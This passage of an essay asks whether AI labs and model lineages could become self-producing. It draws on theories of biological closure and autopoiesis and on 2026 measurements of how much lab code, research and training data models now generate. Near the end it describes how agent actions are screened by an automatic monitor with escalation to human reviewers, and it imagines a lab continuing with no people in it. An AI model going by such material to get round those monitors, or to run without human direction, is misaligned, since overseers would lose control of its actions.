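The machine system would be nonbiological, and Mossio and Bich consider closure highly unlikely in such systems. They argue that only complex chemical structures could channel energy and matter well enough to sustain it, and in 2014 they knew of no clear nonbiological example outside theoretical and computer models. But they accept that a nonbiological system with closure would have purposes of its own.

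Mossio and Bich treat artifacts differently, pointing out that a computer's parts do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart. A lab's chips and stored weights would also survive the lab's collapse, at least for some years. Including people therefore changes how Mossio and Bich would classify the whole system, but it does not make the models any less like artifacts.

If the closed system is the whole economy, it was closed before computers existed, because farmers, smiths and toolmakers had kept one another supplied for centuries. AI models would be a new part of that system, and a lab would be self-producing only in the loose sense that a heart is, as part of a larger system that maintains it.

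### The lab's view of automation

In *Four views of AI automation*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka compares automation from the perspectives of the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy, and asks which of them speeds up its own progress. His question is about self-improvement, but it can also help check the choice of which system to examine for self-production.

Paleka argues that the lab is the right choice. As of 2025, he writes, a model's research skills implied little about the abilities of later models, because those depended on many other things. More productive researchers improve the lab's models, but this rarely makes the researchers themselves more productive later. Economic growth helps pay for computing power, but Paleka considers this a second-order effect. A lab, by contrast, knows where its bottlenecks are. It can record what its researchers do, train models to do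 the same, and move resources where they speed up the work most.

His argument is less convincing against the software lineage than it was in 2025, now that models write most of the code at a lab such as Anthropic. But he identifies a gap in that lineage, since code and weights alone do not determine how many chips should serve customers and how many should train a successor. Somebody at the lab has to decide, or set up a program to do it.

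In what Bich calls regulatory control, some parts of an organism sense its condition and adjust what other parts do. He notes that closure in an ecosystem need not involve such control. A lab's managers, budgets and monitoring systems play a similar role, while no one runs a whole market economy this way. In this respect, the lab is more like an organism than the economy is. But this does not show that the lab produces itself, since it can direct all its chips without being able to make any.

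Paleka expects the model and the lab to become harder to tell apart. Models learn some jobs by imitating staff, and reinforcement learning lets them do other things that no employee did. He predicts that Claude will eventually take most of Anthropic's actions. The lab system would then have fewer people in it and look more like the machine system. But even if Claude took all of Anthropic's actions, Anthropic would still depend on chips from factories that other companies' employees keep running.

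## Whether computing machines could be closed at all

Several theorists think no computing machine could be closed. They would deny that the machine system produced itself even if robots and AI models took over every job that people now do for it, from mining copper to replacing worn parts in chip factories. Their arguments start from different premises, and some apply to software but not to factories.

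### Rosen's argument from computation

When a lathe turns a steel bar into a shaft, the bar is what Aristotle called the material cause of the shaft, and the lathe is an efficient cause. For Rosen, an organism is closed to efficient causation, meaning that it makes all of its own efficient causes. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his model of a cell in three equations:

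1. B = f(A). Metabolism (f) turns food and energy (A) into the cell's network of chemical reactions (B).
2. f = Φ(B). A repair process (Φ) uses B to rebuild f.
3. Φ = B(f). The network B also acts as a maker, and uses f to rebuild Φ.

Without the third equation, something else would have to make Φ, something else would have to make that, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by treating B as both a product and a maker.

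Rosen's closure is stricter than closure of constraints. The workshop with the lathe and the milling machine has closure of constraints but not Rosen's closure, because the machinist comes from outside.

Rosen's case against machines runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms are closed to efficient causation.
2. If a computer can simulate a system, each role that a part plays is a separate state, which one could split off from the others.
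3. Splitting B the maker from B the product leaves the maker without a source. It then needs a maker of its own, and the regress returns.
4. A simulation has to finish in a finite number of steps. No computer can therefore simulate an organism, and organisms are not machines.

The first premise is open to question. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) points out that closure does not follow from Rosen's equations and is a hypothesis to test on actual organisms. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument models living systems as if time and material made no difference. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, question two further assumptions behind the proof. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie has defended the proof against such attacks.

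Mossio, Longo and Stewart reply to the third step. They use lambda calculus, a notation in which the same expression can serve as a program or as the data that a program works on, and which can express anything a computer can compute. If fA stands for f applied to A, Rosen's equations become B = fA, f = ΦB and Φ = Bf. Putting the first and third into the second gives:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let G be the rule that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then means that G leaves f unchanged. Lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that gives, for any rule, an expression which that rule leaves unchanged. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it.

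In programming terms, f writes B, B writes Φ, and Φ writes f. Mossio, Longo and Stewart consider this circularity ordinary. They offer the construction only as proof that a computable solution exists, since it doesn't explain how metabolism works. They also suspect that a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulent chemistry inside a cell.

Rubin and colleagues defend Rosen by pointing out that he counted a process as simulable only if the computer eventually halts with an answer, whereas three programs that keep writing one another never halt. They argue that the model becomes uncomputable if every computation must halt. Checking whether an arbitrary system closes would also face the halting problem, the proven fact that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

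This defense saves the theorem by narrowing "computable" to a meaning that does not suit the question. An organism does not halt with an answer either, and engineers write the programs behind a website to keep running. The halting problem rules out a method for deciding whether every program halts, but one can still prove that a particular loop continues. Rubin and colleagues also object that the three equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme. They may be right, but Mossio, Longo and Stewart also solved the variant that Rosen used in his own proof. Part of the difficulty is that Rosen's best-known book never uses the word "computable," as *Closing the Loop* (2024) notes, so his critics and defenders have had to choose a meaning themselves.

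Rubin and colleagues' main claim is more modest than Rosen's theorem. By "non-computable" they mean that no algorithm fully captures how a living thing produces the conditions for its own existence, and they accept that computers can simulate life in some respects. Someone could accept all of this and still think factories could be closed. A simulated factory makes no chips, but an automated economy would consist of real mines, furnaces and factories. Whether such an economy would make its own parts is a separate question from whether a computer could fully describe it.

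Rosen (1993), in *Drawing the Boundary Between Subject and Object*, denied that any machine or mechanism can contain a closed loop of causes. But he used "machine" and "mechanism" to mean systems without such loops, so his claim is largely true by definition. If an automated economy made all of its own efficient causes, it would not be a machine in Rosen's sense, whatever it was made of.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, revive the argument in a stronger form. They draw on Louie's proof that closure to efficient causation is all-or-nothing to conclude that adding mechanisms to a mechanism can never produce it. They compare the attempt to approximating a curve with shorter and shorter straight lines, which never become curved.

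But a system can gain an all-or-nothing property when its last piece is added. A chain becomes a ring when someone joins its two ends, even though no earlier link made it partly a ring. The first cells presumably arose from chemicals that were not closed, and Bishop and Nasuto accept that each isolated process in an organism is a mechanism. To rule out a closed machine system, they would have to show that factories and robots cannot combine into a closed whole as those chemicals did, and a theorem about abstract networks cannot show this about physical machines.

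### Programs and the hardware that runs them

A simpler argument starts from the fact that software needs hardware:

1. A program does nothing unless a physical machine runs it.
2. Running the program does not produce the machine.
3. A closed system produces the things that do its work.
4. No program is therefore closed.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart accept this argument despite their reply to Rosen. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They regard the head as the machine's only efficient cause, and note that nobody has built a Turing machine that makes its own head. When three programs write one another on a real computer, they simulate closure, but the processor does all the writing and is itself made in a factory.

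If closure means Rosen's closure, the argument shows conclusively that the software lineage is not closed. Under closure of constraints, chips could count as surroundings, like the bacterium's flask. But chips carry out the instructions in the code, so they are more like a cell's ribosomes, which the cell makes itself. *A Matter of Time* holds that life is distinctive because its symbols, such as genes, help to build the mechanisms that interpret them. Successive models and their code do not help to build the chips that run them, however much of the code the models write.

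The second premise is false for the machine system. Chips already control the machines that make new chips, and some of the new chips could later run the same programs. A chip would help make other chips rather than itself, just as ribosomes make proteins that go into other ribosomes.

Another version of the argument is that computation is not in the hardware. Bishop and Nasuto point out that one circuit can count as two different logic gates. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if "high" means 1, and OR if "high" means 0. What it computes therefore depends on how an observer labels the voltages, but membership in a closed system should not depend on an observer's labels.

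Bishop and Nasuto report a good reply from the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who says that labels need an observer but voltages affect one another whatever anyone calls them. Bishop and Nasuto accept this, and it is all that closure requires. If the charges stored in a memory chip make a robot arm pick up a wafer, they constrain the arm's motion under any labeling. Bishop and Nasuto, who are concerned with consciousness, answer that causal organization still isn't enough without a metabolism. An older theory of what living things are also requires a metabolism.

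### Autopoiesis and the robot that orders its own parts

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-making, in 1972. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes their definition. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components, and the components regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. A car factory is the opposite case, because it makes cars and not car factories. The argument against computing machines then has three premises:

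1. A self-producing system continually regenerates its own material parts.
2. It also makes and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings.
3. Computing machines do neither, since other people and machines make their parts and their casings.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses autopoiesis to argue against consciousness in AI. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires autopoiesis. He also challenges the third premise, because he thinks engineers could build an autopoietic robot with familiar tools.

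His imagined robot runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low. It walks on two legs and uses a gyroscope, tilt detectors and cameras to stay upright. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it loses power. When it detects a fault, perhaps in its upper left leg, it orders a replacement. It scans the new part and rejects it if it is incompatible. Otherwise, it disconnects the old part and installs the new one. It can even replace any of its three processors. If one fails, the robot ejects it and runs on the other two until a replacement arrives.

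A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. The robot uses internal sensors to detect light through cracks and cameras to inspect the outside, and it replaces damaged pieces. Schwitzgebel adds an enemy in case autopoiesis requires repelling intruders. Some shipments contain fakes that look compatible but would ruin the robot, and it has to get better at spotting them as the fakes improve.

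Schwitzgebel anticipates the objection that the robot doesn't make its own parts. He replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also do some simple manufacturing, such as joining three pieces delivered separately into a leg. He also considers the objection that the robot replaces parts only now and then, but sees no obvious reason why replacement must be continuous. If it must, the robot could live in acid that constantly eats its shell, and repair the coating with lacquer that flows through tiny tubes from a refillable bag.

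Whether ordering a part counts as producing it depends on what the order changes. A leg motor's windings, gears and connection to the hip all matter for its role. The supplier makes the windings and gears, and the robot makes only the connection. A robot that orders from a catalog chooses among motors that others designed. If it sent its own design to a machine shop, the robot would supply one constraint on the motor's production, because the design would shape the motor and stay unchanged while the shop worked. The shop would supply the other constraints.

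The comparison of processors with vitamins and amino acids is weaker than it looks. The body joins hundreds of amino acids into a protein whose working shape did not exist in the food. Some vitamins arrive almost ready for use, but the body builds the enzymes they assist. A processor arrives already able to compute, so it is more like a transplanted heart, which the patient's body maintains but did not grow.

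The three-piece leg is a better reply, since assembly does produce something the leg needs. The robot may therefore meet the literal definition of closure, as the lathe and the milling machine do. Schwitzgebel goes further, saying one could argue that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic because it repels viruses, updates its software and indirectly leads him to install new parts. If that is enough, autopoiesis is very easy to achieve.

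A wider boundary would change the answer. If the system included the motor factory, its suppliers and the delivery trucks, it would produce the part itself. An order for the part would then be an internal signal, like a hormone that makes the liver release sugar.

Schwitzgebel's point about periodic replacement is better supported. Closure of constraints allows parts to last for different lengths of time, and some proteins in the lens of the human eye last a lifetime. Organisms and machines do differ in what happens when the work stops. Bich notes that organisms cannot shut down their own processes except in extreme cases such as bacterial spores, and that even spores do so only partially. Without power, Schwitzgebel's robot would collapse into a pile of working modules, and someone could put it back together. Requiring parts that constantly decay would exclude the machine system, but that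 requirement would need a further argument for why a system that replaces its parts every ten years produces itself any less than one that replaces them every day.

The boundary is a harder problem for the machine system, because its mines, factories and data centers would lie on several continents with nothing like a membrane around them. Schwitzgebel suggests that a group of robots could maintain itself by recruiting and ejecting members, which would give it a boundary of membership rather than space. Closure of constraints doesn't require a physical boundary, so the machine system could be closed even if it didn't meet Maturana and Varela's definition.

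### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

There is also an intuitive argument that machines that build other machines must make simpler ones each generation, because a factory is usually more complicated than its products. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how organisms avoid this decline, and whether machines above some threshold of complexity could avoid it too.

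By 1948 he had a design, which *From Idea to Reality* describes. The machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that holds a coded description of a machine. The building unit can build whatever the tape describes. Reproduction would seem to lead to another regress, because a complete description of the machine would have to include the tape, and so would have to include a description of the description. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape twice:

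1. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and builds a new set of units.
2. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. The new machine receives the duplicate and can repeat the process.

Cells also use their DNA in both ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy. Rosen's B and the lambda calculus solution depend on a similar double role. Because the offspring inherits the tape, a change to the tape can produce a machine that does more than its parent. So in self-construction, the maker does not logically have to be more complicated than its product.

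Rosen rejected the design as a model of life because, according to Rubin and colleagues, he thought it confused a universal computer with a universal constructor. Being able to compute any description is indeed different from being able to build any object. Rubin and colleagues add that the automaton follows rules imposed from outside, so it does not produce its own organization. If this second objection covers every outside rule, it also excludes organisms, since they do not make the laws of physics.

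It has more force against the only version that von Neumann worked out in detail, a machine on a grid of squares, each of which changes state according to its neighbors. The machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, a simplified one, did not appear until 1995. The grid's rules remove many of the problems an engineer would have to solve, because squares change state without fuel and nothing wears out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, consider this model harder to turn into a useful physical machine than von Neumann's other, less formal one.

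In the other model, a robot moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, the robot picks up a part, tests whether it is the one its tape specifies, throws it back if not, and tries again. Schwitzgebel's robot does much the same with its deliveries. Neither design explains where the parts come from. *From Idea to Reality* adds that von Neumann's work did not cover fuel and energy, and that his basic machine could not repair damage.

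Von Neumann warned in 1949 that the choice of parts could make building a self-reproducing machine too easy a task. If the parts are too large and do too much, he said, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it." He also warned against parts so small that other questions take over. A machine that builds copies of itself from finished processors leaves most of the difficult manufacturing to someone else. Von Neumann's design includes no estimate of how many mines, refineries and factories a system starting from ore and sand would need to make a single processor.

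## AI that writes lab code and does research

Of the three candidates, the software lineage has the most evidence, because labs have begun to measure how much of their code and research comes from models. Most of these measurements count output, such as lines of code or hours of running time. Closure depends on which constraints on the next model's training come from earlier models and whether the lab could get them elsewhere, which is harder to count.

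### Code and the systems that run it

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic counted the lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that lets a model edit and run code by itself over many steps). The true share for May may be higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other programs, rather than people, generated some of the remainder.

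The company's October securities filing gives a figure of over 90% for September, but it may count more than production code. By June, Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, so the share may not have risen by ten points over the summer.

Anthropic also merged eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic thinks the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A long program can do the same job as a short one, and staff now ask Claude to build exploratory tools and do overdue cleanups that nobody would otherwise have taken on.

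Code helps produce a successor only if it works. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Anthropic also had a separate Claude model judge whether each coding session clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer did not know what the answer would look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. The judge might share some of Claude's blind spots, so the rise is better evidence than the 76%.

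Models also repair the systems that the code runs on. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

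At OpenAI, agents have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give one another. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day. This adds up the hours of all agents running in parallel, so ten agents that each spent an hour on the same dead end would add ten hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at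 Anthropic*, report six agent hours for each employee hour in August. The two figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's covers only its research organization, but both show that agents are now part of ordinary work.

### Experiments

Anthropic warns against taking literally the 52-fold speedup that Claude achieved on the company's test of rewriting training code. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and the result does not measure how much faster real training runs have become. The score is useful for comparing successive models, which went from about a 3-fold to about a 52-fold speedup in a year, or for comparing a model with a skilled person. The test shows that models have become very good at experiments in which someone else has set the goal and the measure of success.

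A project from April 2026 left more of the work to Claude. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. What counted was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

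share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

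The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because they worked about ten times as many hours as two people working ordinary weeks would have. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so it did not straightforwardly become part of how the company makes Claude. The result is good evidence that agents can carry out the middle of a research project when people handle the beginning and end.

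Agents need more help with ordinary research tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used an AI classifier to examine tasks whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would have taken. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Some of those interventions may have been small, and some of the tasks would probably have succeeded without them. Still, OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering, and that they need more as tasks become more complex.

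OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents are probably part of the reason, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period.

### How much of the work models lead

Code and experiments are only some of what a lab does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has published a taxonomy of the work that goes into developing frontier models. Its design follows O\*NET, a long-established system for classifying occupations, and it has six phases:

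1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests, hardware and the service for customers.
5. Analyze experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

OpenAI used this taxonomy to sort the tokens, or word fragments, that its researchers' coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

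Anthropic went further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), introducing an index that estimates how much of each kind of work its models lead. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part. The levels then rise through AI assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise, and AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

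Anthropic built a list of tasks by sampling about 15,000 pieces of model development work from its July records, including Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned it an automation level.

By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none of it was fully autonomous.

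The method has two likely biases. First, Claude rated Claude's contribution, and Anthropic would need to compare a sample of the ratings with those of independent people to learn how much that matters. Second, the task list came from written records, which probably capture a bug report better than a conversation in which two managers drop a project. Such decisions may therefore count for less in the index than they do in setting the lab's direction. Neither bias casts much doubt on the large rise since February, or on the absence of work at AL5, since a generous rater would have been more likely to find such work than to miss it.

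### Who chooses the direction

OpenAI's finding about planning is limited evidence that people make nearly all the big decisions, because a decision takes few words. An agent could choose between two research programs in a single sentence and then write a million tokens of code to carry out its choice. OpenAI's direct description of people's role is more informative. According to the company, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

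Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in a research project. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a detour. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Ideas from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

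The researchers had gone wrong at all 129 moments, which gave the models an easy opponent. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results together allow a rough calculation. Suppose that every moment in research is of one kind or the other, and that a fraction *f* are moments at which the researcher is about to go astray. The model then has the better idea in this share of cases:

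0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

This exceeds one half only if *f* is above about 0.68, so a lab would gain by letting the model choose every step only if its researchers were going astray more than about two-thirds of the time. Asking the model for a second opinion could help at a much lower error rate, if the researcher can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The test also compares a path that someone followed with one that nobody tried, so the judge had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led.

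Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most. It replies that great ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are already good at this. The company adds that models may eventually acquire research taste too, just as they learned to explain jokes.

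This is a reasonable argument that progress can be fast while people do only a small part of the work, but it is much less useful as an argument about closure. If a lab needed one hour of human judgment for every thousand hours of agent work, and could do nothing worthwhile without that hour, it would still depend on people, just as it did when they wrote all the code.

### Whether the work speeds up the next model

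All this activity might still do little to improve the resulting models. Staff surveys are one way to find out. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions.

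METR later tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

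The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

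The cause of the acceleration matters more to the question of self-production than its size does. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

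Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR took no payment, which gives its independence some weight, but Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public.

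Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the real figure was plausibly higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

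Anthropic's safety policy also defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research could plausibly be the cause. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

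An eightfold rise in code and a doubling in the pace of progress can easily both be true. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-day project consists of six days of coding and four days of planning and review. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes three-quarters of a day and the whole project takes 4.75 days, a speedup of about 2.1. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take four days.

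Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. But a lab can hand some of the reviewing to AI too. A Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and automated review may help explain why.

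### What would happen without the models, or without the people

Four kinds of constraint in this work help shape a successor, not counting training data and graders. A research priority is one because it steers months of experiments and usually stays the same while they run.

| Constraint | What it channels | What models contribute | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and serving code | Training runs and responses to requests | Most of the lines and some of the review | Goals, further review and the remaining lines |
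| Settings of the computing cluster | Training jobs | Diagnosis and repair of many faults | Access and instructions |
| Experimental findings | The design of the next model | Tests of ideas, and sometimes the ideas | The problem and the way of scoring answers |
| Research priorities | The choice of experiments | Suggestions | The decisions |

The share of lines that Claude writes does not show how much a successor depends on Claude. The debugging flag that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs was a tiny part of the codebase. An engineer could probably delete thousands of lines of exploratory tools without changing the next model. Knowing who wrote the code also doesn't show whether the lab could have managed without them. One way to find out is to imagine removing either the models or the people and work out what would happen.

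If every model at a lab stopped helping its staff tomorrow, but the chips and stored files were unaffected, a training run already under way could continue because its code would still be there. Engineers would have to watch the run, fix faults and write new code themselves. This is possible, since Anthropic built its first models that way. The engineers would supply what the models no longer did, as biologists do when they feed a bacterium that has lost CTP synthase.

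METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much a lab would slow down without AI. If progress is running at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would leave the lab at about 1.2 times the old rate, so it would still make successors, but more slowly.

That calculation depends on people being able to go back to their old ways of working, which becomes less certain each month. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior jobs now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment relative to technical expertise. The OpenAI team that stopped its help sessions would have to restart them. Changes like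 these can deepen a lab's dependence on its models even when the models' share of the lines of code written stays the same.

Losing a single model would matter much less. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure research environments. During the next week, the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They were studying and training Astra rather than using it as a coding assistant, but the episode shows how quickly a lab can substitute one model for another.

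If the people left and the models stayed, little might change for the first few hours, because people already see very few of the agents' individual actions. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks actions before agents carry them out. In August, the monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

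Longer tasks would begin to fail sooner. On OpenAI's figures, someone stepped in during half or more of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the lab could lose up to all of those if no one were there to help. After that, the agents would run out of assignments. Someone could keep them working by telling them in advance to choose their own next task whenever they finished one. But Anthropic's test suggests that models would often choose worse than a researcher who was on the right track, and a bad choice early on could waste months of computing. No one knows how long a lab could go on like this before it failed to produce a working successor, and Anthropic's index contains no fully autonomous work from which to estimate it.

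## AI that generates and grades training data

Besides writing code, a lab's models generate some of the data their successors learn from and grade some of the answers those successors give during training.

### How a model helps to train another

A model can contribute in five ways, and a lab can combine them:

1. It writes examples. Given a passage about a battle, for instance, it lists facts that follow from the passage, and the successor trains on the list.
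2. It sets tasks, such as mathematics problems of a suitable difficulty.
3. It scores answers, either by comparing them with an answer key or by giving its own opinion.
4. It judges conduct. The lab gives it written principles, perhaps that an assistant should be honest, and asks which of two replies follows them better. The successor learns to give the kind of reply that the judge prefers.
5. It acts as a teacher. The lab records its outputs and trains a student model to imitate them, a method called distillation.

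Models took over these jobs gradually. In 2022, the STaR method had a model write out its reasoning on problems people had set, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model failed, STaR gave it the answer and had it work backward to the reasoning. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, points out that people still did the grading, in the sense that they supplied the goals and the right answers.

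Later methods let models grade training data as well as generate it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) explains that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but that a model's current ability to judge limits how far it can improve by using its own grades.

Training data is a constraint, like training code. If a model writes training examples and nobody edits them, the examples depend directly on that model's weights, and the successor's weights depend directly on the examples. This gives the software lineage a second loop, in addition to the one through training code.

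### Model collapse

Labs want synthetic data, which models generate, partly because the supply of human-written text is limited. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that the largest language models will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic data. But if each generation of models simply learns to imitate the one before, its outputs can lose their variety, a problem researchers call model collapse.

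Suppose a model has learned that 50% of people name tea as their favorite hot drink, 30% coffee and 20% cocoa. The model writes ten answers, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the ten answers is cocoa is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If that happens, no later model will ever answer cocoa, because nothing in the data mentions it. If cocoa survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation, and eventually only one drink remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives a general rule that, in this kind of loop, the chance that an answer ends up as the only one equals its original share, so cocoa would be the last drink left one time in five.

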